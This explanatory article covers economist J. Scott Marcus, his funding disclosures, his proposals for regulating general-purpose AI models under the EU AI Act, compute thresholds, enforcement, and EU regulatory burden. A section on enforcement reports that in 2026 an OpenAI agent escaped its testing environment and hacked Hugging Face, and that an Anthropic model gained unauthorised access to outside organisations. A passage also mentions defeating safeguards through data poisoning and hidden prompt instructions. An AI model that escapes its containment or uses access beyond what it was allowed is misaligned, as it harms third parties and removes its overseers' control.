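# J. Scott Marcus on EU digital policy and the AI Act

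## Marcus's career and the EU laws he analyses

J. Scott Marcus is an economist, engineer and policy analyst who writes about how the European Union regulates digital technology. He works at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, and at the European University Institute (EUI) near Florence. People read him mainly for his work on what the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act should require of companies that build large general-purpose models, whether the growing body of EU digital law holds back European firms, and how the EU should apply its platform rules when the United States objects. He previously had a long career in telecommunications, first as an engineer, then as a regulator's adviser and a consultant.

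### From internet backbones to Brussels

Marcus has a bachelor's degree in political science from the City College of New York, specialising in public administration, and a master's from Columbia University's engineering school. Until 2001 he was chief technology officer of Genuity, formerly GTE Internetworking, which ran one of the world's largest internet backbones (long-distance networks that carry traffic between smaller ones). He also wrote a textbook on data network design. From 2000 to 2002 he sat on the board of the American Registry for Internet Numbers, which allocates internet addresses in North America.

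In August 2001 Marcus joined the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, as Senior Advisor for Internet Technology. FCC chairman Michael Powell said in the agency's *J. Scott Marcus Named Senior Advisor for Internet Technology* (2001) that it wanted Marcus's technical expertise while it assessed the internet's effect on the communications industry. The post ranked with those of the FCC's chief economist and chief technologist, according to Bruegel's profile *J. Scott Marcus*, and he held it until 2005.

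Marcus first worked inside the EU institutions in 2004, when the FCC lent him to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, on a grant from the German Marshall Fund of the United States. He spent the first half of that year there, according to his biography on the internet-policy site CircleID, and worked on a public consultation about internet telephony. The Commission had to decide how far rules for telephone companies should bind firms that carried calls as internet data. Lawmakers faced a similar problem two decades later, when chatbots arrived halfway through the drafting of the AI Act.

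From 2005 to 2015, Marcus was a director of WIK-Consult in Germany, the consulting arm of the research institute WIK. WIK began in 1982 as the think tank of the German post and telecommunications ministry, and the federal government still owns it. It is a non-profit with a grant-funded research programme. WIK-Consult does client work for the Commission, foreign regulators, associations and private companies.

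During those years, Marcus also wrote an expert statement for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil liberties group, in its lawsuit against the telephone company AT&T over alleged help with government surveillance. A federal court released the 40-page document in June 2006. Salon (2006) reported that he concluded a secret AT&T installation was most likely there for government surveillance. He was later an unpaid expert witness for the EFF in *Jewel v. NSA*, a long-running suit against the National Security Agency and former US officials.

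Marcus then became a senior fellow at Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, until 2024. During this period he produced his best-known writing on generative AI and worked on a dataset of EU digital legislation. He is now an Associate Senior Research Fellow in the CEPS unit that covers regulation and the digital economy, and a part-time professor at the EUI's Centre for a Digital Society, where he also sits on the scientific committee. His posts at Bruegel, CEPS and the EUI overlapped, as an older EUI profile lists all three together. Throughout, he has also worked as an independent consultant on the regulation of electronic communications.

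### Who pays for the work

Both think tanks take money from companies that EU digital law regulates. Bruegel gets about 31% of its funding from member governments, 30% from corporate members, 9% from institutional members (chiefly central banks and public lenders) and the rest from other revenue, such as projects. Bruegel (2025) names Amazon, Apple, Google, Huawei, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among the corporate members. Under the rules in Bruegel's *Transparency*, each corporate member pays €50,000 a year, and no member of any kind may supply more than 5% of the budget. Members elect the board and help to shape the research programme. The conclusions are the authors' own, and Bruegel takes no institutional position.

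CEPS depends more on public contracts. Just over 40% of its net income in 2025 came from EU tenders and grants, about 16% from foundations and 14% from membership fees, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its corporate members include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. They pay €15,000 or €30,000 a year, depending on the package, and CEPS limits any one member's contribution to 2.5% of its annual income. The EUI gets most of its money from its member states and the Commission. Its Centre for a Digital Society also receives contributions from "market donors" (Centre for a Digital Society, *Donors*), and an EUI committee regularly reviews such private gifts.

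The money comes from both sides of the disputes Marcus writes about. Large technology companies pay membership fees, and the Commission, whose proposals he often criticises, pays for research. This funding doesn't determine whether a particular argument of his is right. The caps make it hard for any single company to threaten either think tank by leaving, but they do less to limit the combined influence of an industry.

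Marcus's own earnings are probably more telling. Bruegel requires its scholars to publish their outside interests every year, and five of his declarations cover January 2019 to December 2023. The form classifies each activity as unpaid, paid or "significantly paid". In the declaration Marcus signed in March 2023, "paid" means up to €5,000 and "significantly paid" means more than that.

| Client | Work that Marcus declared, 2019–2023 | Payment |
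|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Studies of 5G and millimetre-wave radio, mobile roaming, incentives to build fast broadband, and the EU's net neutrality rules | Paid or significantly paid, depending on the study |
| European Parliament, economic affairs committee | Study of a possible framework for Open Finance (the sharing of customers' financial data between firms) | Paid |
| OECD | Study of broadband worldwide; media part of a review of Brazil | Significantly paid |
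| Regulators in Bahrain, Thailand and Germany | Roaming charges in the Gulf states; the charges networks pay each other to complete calls; how internet networks exchange traffic | Significantly paid (Bahrain, Thailand); paid (Germany) |
| Others | A class for European judges, a workshop talk in Guangzhou, two interviews | Paid, in part as small honoraria |

Much of this work came to him through a main contractor. For example, Visionary Analytics, a Lithuanian firm, paid him for the broadband study, and WIK-Consult ran the later net neutrality work. The unpaid entries include the EFF case, a fellowship at a research institute in Tokyo and, in the declaration of June 2021, a project on international data transfers with universities in China, Japan and the United States. Marcus's *Annual Disclosure of Outside Interests* for January 2019 to May 2020 lists contributions to the US Democratic Party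 under political commitments. The later forms list "none".

None of the five declarations lists a large platform or AI company as a client, and none of the contracts concerned AI. The biggest recurring client was the Commission. This is evidence against the suspicion that Marcus argues on behalf of a technology firm that pays him, but only up to the end of 2023, where the last declaration, from January 2024, stops. The declarations do not cover the years in which he wrote from CEPS about simplification and the quarrel with Washington.

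### How an EU law comes about

The EU can legislate only where the treaties between its 27 member states give it the power to. For digital law, that is usually the power to regulate the internal market, which exists so that goods and services can move freely between member states. This legal basis explains some features of EU digital law that surprise outsiders. For example, Margot Kaminski and Andrew Selbst, two American law professors, point out in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the Act's first article lists the working of the market and the uptake of AI alongside the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. They think it is a mistake to read the Act purely as a product of European caution.

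Only the Commission can propose a law. Under its own Better Regulation rules, it should first consult the public and publish an impact assessment, a study of the likely costs and benefits of different options. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and to the Council of the EU, which is made up of national ministers. Each drafts its own amendments. Their negotiators settle the differences in informal meetings called trilogues, which the Commission also attends, and Parliament and the Council then adopt the agreed text. The AI Act took three years to complete this process.

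The Commission's impact assessment covers its original proposal. If Parliament or the Council later adds something large, the addition can become law without a comparable study of its effects. This happened with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission made its proposal before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers wrote a separate set of provisions for these models during the negotiations.

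The finished law is either a directive, which requires member states to pass their own laws within certain limits, or a regulation, which binds people and companies directly. The EU chooses a regulation when it wants the same rule everywhere. Its data protection law began as a directive and became a regulation after the national versions had diverged. The AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act are all regulations, although they are called acts.

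Many details of an EU law remain unsettled when it is adopted. A regulation enters into force on one date, but its duties usually begin to apply later, sometimes in several steps. Meanwhile the Commission writes guidelines, and it can change certain parts of the law by itself where the text allows. Much of the AI Act's detail comes from technical standards written by a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies. Kaminski and Selbst call the result a "legal exoskeleton", hard law around a soft interior, and worry about the legitimacy of leaving such choices to standards committees.

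National authorities, the Commission, or both enforce the three laws, and each law divides the work differently. A person who thinks a company has broken EU law normally has to go to a national court, which can ask the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret that law. The AI Act leaves less room for such cases than the data protection rules do because, as Kaminski and Selbst note, it does not itself give individuals a right of redress.

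### The AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It mainly binds providers, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use one in their work. Importers and distributors have smaller duties. A provider outside Europe comes under the Act when it places a system on the EU market. The duties depend chiefly on the system's purpose. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of agency that checks toys and lifts, enforce most of the Act. The AI Office, a unit inside the Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models, who have separate duties.

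The Act's core comes from EU product safety law. The Act bans a short list of practices and classes a longer list of uses as high-risk. A system intended for a high-risk use must pass a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements, before it can go on sale with the CE mark used on other products. Nearly all other systems are free of such requirements, though voluntary codes of conduct are available. However, some systems, such as chatbots, must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine.

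A program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates counts as high-risk because recruitment is on the high-risk list. Once the high-risk duties apply, the company that makes the program (the provider) will have to manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the product so that a person can oversee it. For this kind of system, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The employer who buys the program (the deployer) has to follow the instructions for use, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell applicants that the system plays a part in decisions about them.

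Suppose the same software company also sells a tool that corrects the spelling in job advertisements. The company has none of these duties for that tool. If it also sold a product that infers employees' emotions at work from their faces, that product would be banned unless it was used for medical or safety reasons. All three products could use much the same underlying technology.

This works well enough when one company builds a system for one job and another company uses it for that job. Kaminski and Selbst argue that the Act assumes AI is built and used this way, and that the assumption fails for general-purpose systems, because the developer of a model that can rank candidates, correct spelling and write software cannot point to a single intended use.

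### The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online intermediaries handle content and goods that other people put online. It applies to internet access providers, hosting companies, marketplaces, social networks and search engines that serve users in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters. The duties grow with the type and size of the service. Any hosting company must give people a way to report illegal content and must give reasons when it removes a user's post. Platforms must also handle complaints, though the smallest firms are exempt from most of the platform duties. The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as "very large" because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess every year what risks their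 services create, for example for elections or children, act to reduce them and pay for an independent audit. Other EU and national laws determine what is illegal. National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators oversee the ordinary duties, usually in the country where the company has its EU base. The Commission alone enforces the extra duties of the largest services, and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A platform that moderates content with AI can come under both the DSA and the AI Act.

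The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is about competition, and it binds far fewer companies. It applies to "gatekeepers", firms that other businesses cannot easily avoid if they want to reach customers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has had at least €7.5 billion of annual turnover in the EU for three years, or has a market value of at least €75 billion, and it runs a "core platform service", such as a search engine, app store, operating system or social network. The service must operate in at least three member states and have 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. The company can contest the presumption. In September 2023 the Commission named the first six gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. All six are CEPS members today, directly or through a subsidiary. A gatekeeper has six months to comply with a list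 of rules for each designated service. For instance, it may not rank its own products above those of rivals, or combine personal data from different services without the user's consent. The Commission only has to show that the gatekeeper broke a rule, whereas under ordinary competition law it would first have to show that a dominant company had abused its position, which can take most of a decade. The Commission is the sole enforcer, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

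## How the AI Act should regulate general-purpose models

In the summer of 2023, the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, and the Parliament had drafted duties for the companies behind systems such as ChatGPT. Marcus assessed that draft in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* (Bruegel, 2023). He welcomed the new duties but thought that only providers of a small group of important models should have to meet all of them in full. The final Act also has two tiers but sorts models differently.

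### Marcus's 2023 proposal

Marcus began with the problem that rules based on intended use poorly suit general-purpose systems, which Kaminski and Selbst also describe. He wrote about foundation models, which learn from vast amounts of mostly unlabelled data and may have abilities their developers never planned.

The Parliament proposed regulating the model itself, before anyone builds a product with it. Providers would have to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks, with help from independent experts. Marcus gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI knew that the training data had language biases, because more than 60% of websites are in English, so it could foresee some inaccurate or discriminatory answers without knowing every use of the model. Providers would also have to test for performance, predictability, interpretability (how well people can understand how the model works),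 safety and cybersecurity. Finally, they would have to document the model well enough for other companies to build on it and meet their own legal duties.

Marcus thought these duties lacked detail and would depend heavily on later standards and guidance. He also thought they could be too burdensome. If every provider had to meet them in full, he argued, the law might slow innovation and strengthen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which smaller companies would struggle to catch up with even without regulation. He doesn't explain how the duties would favour the larger companies, but presumably much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a company with few customers pays more per customer. He gives no estimate of that cost.

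He therefore proposed a separate class of "systemic foundation models", based on the DSA's stricter treatment of very large platforms. Developers of these models tend to be larger and can better afford intensive compliance. Mistakes by small firms with few customers also usually do far less damage.

A regulator would need a way to identify these models. Before release, it could look at the training data, the computing power used for training and the money invested. Marcus expected these to correlate "somewhat" with a model's later importance and with the provider's ability to pay for compliance. The regulator could also consider how far outsiders can check the model, for example through an open API (an interface that lets other software use it), published source code or a review by vetted experts. After release, it could also consider downloads, use in other companies' services, and revenue.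 The Commission would update the list as the market changed.

Smaller providers would still have to identify risks, test their models and produce documentation, because even a small firm's model can end up in a high-risk product. Their tests could be less intensive but would have to remain "reasonably stringent".

The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Marcus thought the exception appeared to permit training on copyrighted material but had not settled the matter in practice. He wanted the AI Act to amend the directive to say which uses are allowed and when developers owe royalties. He also wanted international benchmarks for identifying systemic models and comparing their energy use. Under his proposals, providers of systemic models would have to invest heavily in security and in alignment, the work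 of making models behave as people intend. He worried about cyberattacks on AI laboratories and people offering bribes for access to models.

Marcus was undecided about whether a company's internal quality control was enough or whether external experts should examine models before and after release. Since such experts are scarce, he suggested drawing on researchers and civil society, and thought that mandatory incident reporting for systemic models might be a good alternative.

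### What the final Act adopted

Five articles and an annex contain most of the final rules. *Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 defines which general-purpose models have systemic risk, and Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it designates one itself. Article 52 sets the procedure. *Article 53* covers all providers, Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, and *Article 55* adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk.

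| Marcus's proposal | Final Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Full duties only for systemic models | Basic duties for all providers, extra ones for models with systemic risk | Adopted |
| Several criteria, from before and after release | A presumption that rests on computing power; other criteria when the Commission designates a model | Altered |
| A list that the Commission can adjust | A public list, thresholds that the Commission can change, and reassessment on request | Adopted |
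| Risk identification, testing and documentation for everyone | Documentation for most providers; risk assessment and mandatory evaluation only for systemic risk | Altered |
| A clearer Copyright Directive, including on royalties | A copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Altered; nothing on royalties |
| Outside audits (undecided) | Providers must evaluate systemic-risk models, with no general duty to hire outside auditors | Absent |
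| Incident reporting for systemic models | Reports of serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" | Adopted |
| International benchmarks | European standards and, where the Commission chooses, common measurement methods | Altered |
| Heavy investment in safety, alignment and security | Duties to reduce systemic risks and protect the model, with no spending requirement | Altered |

This resemblance does not show that Marcus influenced the Act. He borrowed the tiers from the DSA, which the same institutions had recently adopted. He cites Stanford researchers and Kai Zenner for the criteria, and thanks Zenner for feedback. *The European Union AI Act*, a later Bruegel critique, calls Zenner one of the Act's co-architects in the Parliament. Marcus may well have taken some of the ideas from the negotiations. A brief search found nothing by Marcus on the final rules for general-purpose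 models or the accompanying code of practice, so it is unclear what he thinks of the result.

The Act requires less of the providers of ordinary models than Marcus wanted. Under Article 53, a provider must describe how it tested the model and what it found, but it doesn't have to look for risks or reach any level of safety. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, is exempt from that documentation unless the model has systemic risk, but it still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. If another company builds a high-risk product on the model, that company takes on the duties for the product, possibly with little information about the model. Marcus had wanted the model's provider to do some of this work.

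The copyright rules don't settle his main question, which is when a developer has to pay. Providers must identify and respect rightsholders' decisions to opt out of text and data mining, and the summary may help an author or publisher work out whether a model was trained on their material.

Progress has also been slow on the comparable energy figures Marcus wants. The Commission can prescribe common measurement methods, but it had set energy reporting aside for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

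### How the compute threshold sorts models

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process calculates how to correct it, for a total of about six.

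Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 63% of the threshold. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. The smaller model would exceed the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

The legal total can be higher than this estimate because Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model, which means adapting it with further training after the main run. If the developer of the 70-billion model used another 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations for such work, the model would reach the threshold too.

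Both models are far above the lower threshold of 10²³ operations, beyond which the European Commission treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose, so both providers have the basic duties. The provider of the larger model must also notify the Commission within two weeks, and it can contest the classification if it can show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains.

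A test that counted users could reverse the result. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model runs a free chatbot with 20 million monthly users in the EU, while the 405-billion-parameter model serves 300 engineering firms. If the threshold were five million users, only the smaller model would count as systemic.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) worked out how such a test might operate. Every company that offers a model to enough people, whether or not it developed the model, would report how many users sent the model more than a set number of requests in a given month. The regulator would add up the figures for each model. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues leave the threshold for this total open but suggest it should probably be in the millions.

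Their study also partly tests Marcus's criteria. They reject downloads as a measure because downloads do not show how many people use a model, whether they are in the EU or when they stop. For deciding who must report, they prefer the number of users to revenue or staff, since a small company can serve many people. This weakens Marcus's two reasons for the split, which assume that large companies usually have the widely used models. A small company with a very popular model could do a lot of damage and still struggle to pay for compliance.

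The Act leaves some room for a user test. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, and Annex XIII requires it to consider the number of users. It must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. However, the number of users is only one criterion in a case-by-case decision, and further work on the systemic-risk criteria was another item that the Commission set aside for 2026. For now, most models are probably classified by compute.

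### Is compute a good test of risk?

The case for compute is largely practical. A provider can estimate it before release, when the model has no users to count. The Commission's guidelines, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, add that compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in a single number. The recital calls compute only one of the relevant approximations of capability. Marcus was similarly modest about his pre-release criteria, and he proposed to address their weakness by using several of them and correcting the list later.

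A user count is a sensible proxy for the risks of wide use, and compute is a better one for the risks of dangerous capabilities. Röttger and colleagues argue that wide use spreads a model's biases and errors through society, even if the model is far from the frontier. They think this is almost certainly happening already but is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The most capable models might do much worse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, though experts disagree about how likely that is.

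Marcus put both kinds of criteria on one list without saying how to weigh them. His argument that firms with few customers do less damage works for bias and misinformation, but it is weaker for misuse by organised crime or terrorists, another danger he names, because a single customer may be enough to cause the damage.

Compute also becomes a worse measure of capability over time. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations, and the total leaves out the computation a model performs when it answers a question. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 tens of models were due to pass the threshold within months. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare their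 own firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation and made a review one of its priorities for 2026, but the threshold is still 10²⁵ in the July 2026 text.

It isn't clear whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. The recital defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold should rise as those models improve. This would also fit Marcus's concern for smaller competitors. But if the concern is a model's absolute capabilities, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a developer can now reach the same dangerous capability with less computation. Marcus's text doesn't settle this, since "systemic importance" could refer to either relative or absolute capability.

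Bruegel's later critique points out that small models can be as versatile as large ones while giving less accurate answers, so they are not necessarily low-risk. Marcus's proposal addresses this by requiring a minimum of risk identification and testing from all providers. The final Act dropped most of these requirements for models below the threshold, so the objection is stronger against the Act than against his proposal.

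The same critique raises a problem for his argument about competition. Light duties help a small company start, but the jump in duties at the threshold gives it a reason not to grow past that point, which may keep small developers far from the frontier. Marcus does not discuss this. His broader set of criteria might soften the effect, since companies could not avoid the strict rules just by staying under a single number, but it would also make it harder for them to predict which rules will apply to them.

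A further objection is that people can get around a model's safeguards, for example by corrupting the training data or hiding malicious instructions in ready-made prompts. According to the critique, open models are especially exposed. Marcus has no direct answer. He notes that research on safeguards and alignment gets little funding, and he would require providers to spend more on it, but this helps only if the research produces safeguards that withstand such attacks. He also suggests taking a model's openness into account because it allows independent checks, but he does not weigh this benefit against the risk that openness may make safeguards easier to defeat.

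### The code of practice and enforcement

Articles 53 and 55 state most duties in a sentence or two, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the details. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (Jones Day, *EU AI Act*, 2025). Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 interested parties. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so the code follows the Act's two tiers (Soder and Prović, *From Code to Compliance*, 2025).

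Signing the code is voluntary. A provider that signs can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses, as Meta did, has to show the Commission another adequate means of complying. The technology trade group CCIA complained that the final version "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", in a statement quoted in IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025).

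The code contains the nearest equivalent to Marcus's spending duty. It requires providers to give the people who manage systemic risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The code sets no figure for "appropriate", and the requirement concerns managing the provider's own risks, whereas Marcus was also concerned about funding for alignment research.

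The duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, and the 2026 amendments that postponed the high-risk rules did not delay that date.

Since that date the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and issue fines, as Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that it can also restrict a model's access to the market, and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate models provides some of the outside scrutiny that Marcus was unsure about. But his point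 about scarce experts still applies. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The first test of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models came quickly. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. Incident reporting was already legally required, but the Commission could not yet punish a failure to report.

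Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

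As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or January, but that a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

The harm in these incidents came from models being tested, so criteria based on users or revenue would have been a poor guide to the danger. The incidents support Marcus's emphasis on security, although he was thinking of attackers breaking into laboratories.

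They may also fall outside the Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover internal testing. But under Article 55, providers must assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its use. The sources in Stanciuc's report said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Much may depend on whether the models involved were already on the EU market when they got out.

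## Whether EU regulation holds back competitiveness, and how to simplify it

Marcus's worry that the AI Act would burden small model developers is part of a wider complaint that the EU keeps adding laws without properly checking what they cost or whether they work, and that this hurts European firms. But he has also criticised the Commission's recent attempts to cut the rules back as rushed.

### What Marcus and Draghi blame

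Marcus set out his broadest diagnosis in *Strengthening EU digital competitiveness*, a May 2024 report for the EUI with Maria Alessandra Rossi. Marcus and Rossi ask why Europe has good research and skilled people but no digital companies to match the American and Chinese giants. They look at weak capital markets, a lack of access to skills, burdensome insolvency laws that vary between countries, regulation, the remaining obstacles to the Single Market and inadequate technical infrastructure.

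A growing company can face most of these problems at once. Suppose a Portuguese software firm wants to expand into five other countries. It needs investors who will fund years of losses, and they will want to know what they could recover under local insolvency law if the firm fails. It also has to hire engineers, who are scarce, and follow different rules in each country. EU digital law causes only part of this trouble, and some of it exists because the EU has too few common rules. Repealing EU laws would not solve that problem and might make it worse.

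The EU had already tried to fix these weaknesses, and Marcus and Rossi examine why the results were disappointing. On regulation, they draw on Bruegel's *Simplifying EU law* (2024), by Marcus and the economist Kamil Sekut, which found that two programmes were falling well short. "Think Small" is meant to protect small firms, but officials often treat it as a formality. "One in, one out" is meant to offset the burden of new laws. Exemptions for small firms have also worked less well than lawmakers hoped, because large companies pass their obligations down to their suppliers. Marcus and Rossi want the EU to keep track of a law's costs as lawmakers change it, instead of relying on the estimate for the first draft.

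Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, delivered his report, *The future of European competitiveness*, to the Commission four months later. It covers the whole economy, so it gives much more space to topics such as energy. European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, and four to five times as much for natural gas. But there is plenty of common ground, as Draghi also wants to integrate capital markets and harmonise rules across the Single Market. He discusses insolvency law too, as Inacio (2024) reported for an association of insolvency professionals, and the report has chapters on skills and simplifying rules.

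Marcus has cited Draghi in support of his own views on EU law-making. In *How to achieve better EU laws* (CEPS, October 2024), he quotes Draghi's finding that only 54% of the Commission's impact assessments in 2020, and 45% in 2021, substantially examined the effects on small and medium-sized firms. He also agrees with Draghi that the EU should assess the changes lawmakers make to a proposal. He says little in the paper about Draghi's plans for investment or energy.

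*Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026), by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, points out that many of Draghi's recommendations had been on the agenda for decades. It looks for the reason in the EU's institutions and the incentives they give politicians. Marcus explains one part of the problem similarly, saying that tidying up old laws is hard work and wins few votes.

### Counting EU laws

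Marcus's figures on digital law come from a dataset he compiled with Sekut and Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser who influenced his 2023 proposal. Bruegel published three editions between July 2023 and June 2024. The dataset moved to CEPS with *A dataset of EU legal and policy instruments for the digital world* (Zenner, Marcus and Sekut, 2025), which sorts laws, pending proposals and planned initiatives into 12 categories, from research to finance, and lists the EU bodies that help apply them. A companion dataset covers international instruments, and *The top 20 digital laws that all digital policy experts should know* (Zenner and Marcus, 2025) is a shorter list for people who cannot follow everything.

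From this dataset, Marcus and Sekut counted 7 digital laws in place in 2000, 20 in 2011 and 88 in 2024. These figures probably exaggerate the growth. The July 2025 edition lists current laws, so it includes the EU's 2016 data protection regulation (GDPR) but not the 1995 directive it replaced, and the 2018 telecoms code but not the main 2002 directives that preceded it. It has six laws dated 2000 or earlier and 19 dated 2011 or earlier, close to the 7 and 20 in the count. Marcus and Sekut therefore seem to have left out laws that companies had to follow at the time but that are no longer in force.

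The dataset also defines "digital" broadly: the 2025 edition includes the common VAT system, merger control and toy safety. Some of the growth is certainly real, since neither the AI Act nor the DMA replaced an earlier EU law, but the real growth may be much less than the twelvefold rise in the count.

Marcus and Sekut's other count covers EU law in general. For each Commission term, they measured the average length of the "active text" in the Commission's legislative proposals. Active text means the articles and annexes, which contain the rules, and excludes preambles and explanatory material. Multiplying the average length by the number of proposals gives a rough total for each term.

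| Commission | Proposals | Average active text, in words | Total active text, in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prodi, 1999–2004 | 374 | 4,501 | 1.7 million |
| Barroso II, 2009–2014 | 496 | about 7,900 | 3.9 million |
| Juncker, 2014–2019 | 378 | about 7,800 | 3.0 million |
| Von der Leyen I, 2019–2024 | 431 | 8,582 | 3.7 million |

Proposals fell by 24% under Juncker, who had set out to propose fewer laws, and rose by 14% under von der Leyen. Her first Commission proposed about 2.2 times as much active text as Prodi's, but all of that increase had happened by 2014. Barroso's second Commission proposed slightly more text than her first, so the figures don't support the idea that her Commission was uniquely prolific.

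The period covered is in some doubt, because Marcus's CEPS paper labels the proposals as coming from the first four years of each term, while the Bruegel article treats them as covering whole terms. A separate count supports the recent trend. In Bruegel's *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), Anne Bucher and Elizabeth Golberg found that proposals rose from 408 under Juncker to 462 under von der Leyen.

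Length is a poor measure of burden, partly because it doesn't reflect how many companies a law binds. The DMA is long but at first bound only six, and a short law may bind millions. Extra detail can even save a company money if it removes the need to ask a lawyer what the law means. The count also treats proposals that cut obligations as new text. On the other hand, it leaves out the secondary rules that the Commission adopts under existing laws. Bucher and Golberg found that the number of delegated acts, one kind of secondary rule, rose from 621 to 934 between the two terms.

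Marcus and Sekut call their criteria crude and acknowledge that burden is more complicated than volume. They argue only that the burden is unlikely to be shrinking if the volume of law is growing. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much the laws cost or whether they are worth it.

### Does regulation hold European firms back?

European companies see regulation as a burden. In a European Investment Bank survey that Marcus and Sekut cite, 60.2% of large firms and 65.4% of small and medium-sized ones saw regulation and taxes as a serious obstacle to investment. The survey doesn't separate regulation from taxes, and the regulation includes licences and permits, much of which is national. A comparison with the United States is more useful, because firms complain about rules everywhere. According to the Centre for European Reform's *Better regulation in Europe*, European businesses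 are far more likely than American ones to call regulation a major obstacle.

Surveys measure opinions, but the free-market think tank ECIPE has looked for firmer evidence. Its *Breaking Barriers, Boosting Growth* links a 10% increase in a measure that combines restrictions on services trade with the uptake of digital technology to a 1.3% fall in value added. But this is a correlation, and such restrictions are not the same as EU digital law. Marcus has co-written a study of how platform rules affect productivity, which addresses part of the same problem.

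So regulation probably puts European firms at some disadvantage, but none of this evidence separates the effect of EU digital law from the effects of thin capital markets or 27 sets of national rules. The evidence gives Marcus good grounds for checking laws more carefully, but much weaker grounds for expecting that cutting them would produce a European company like Google.

### How Marcus would repair law-making

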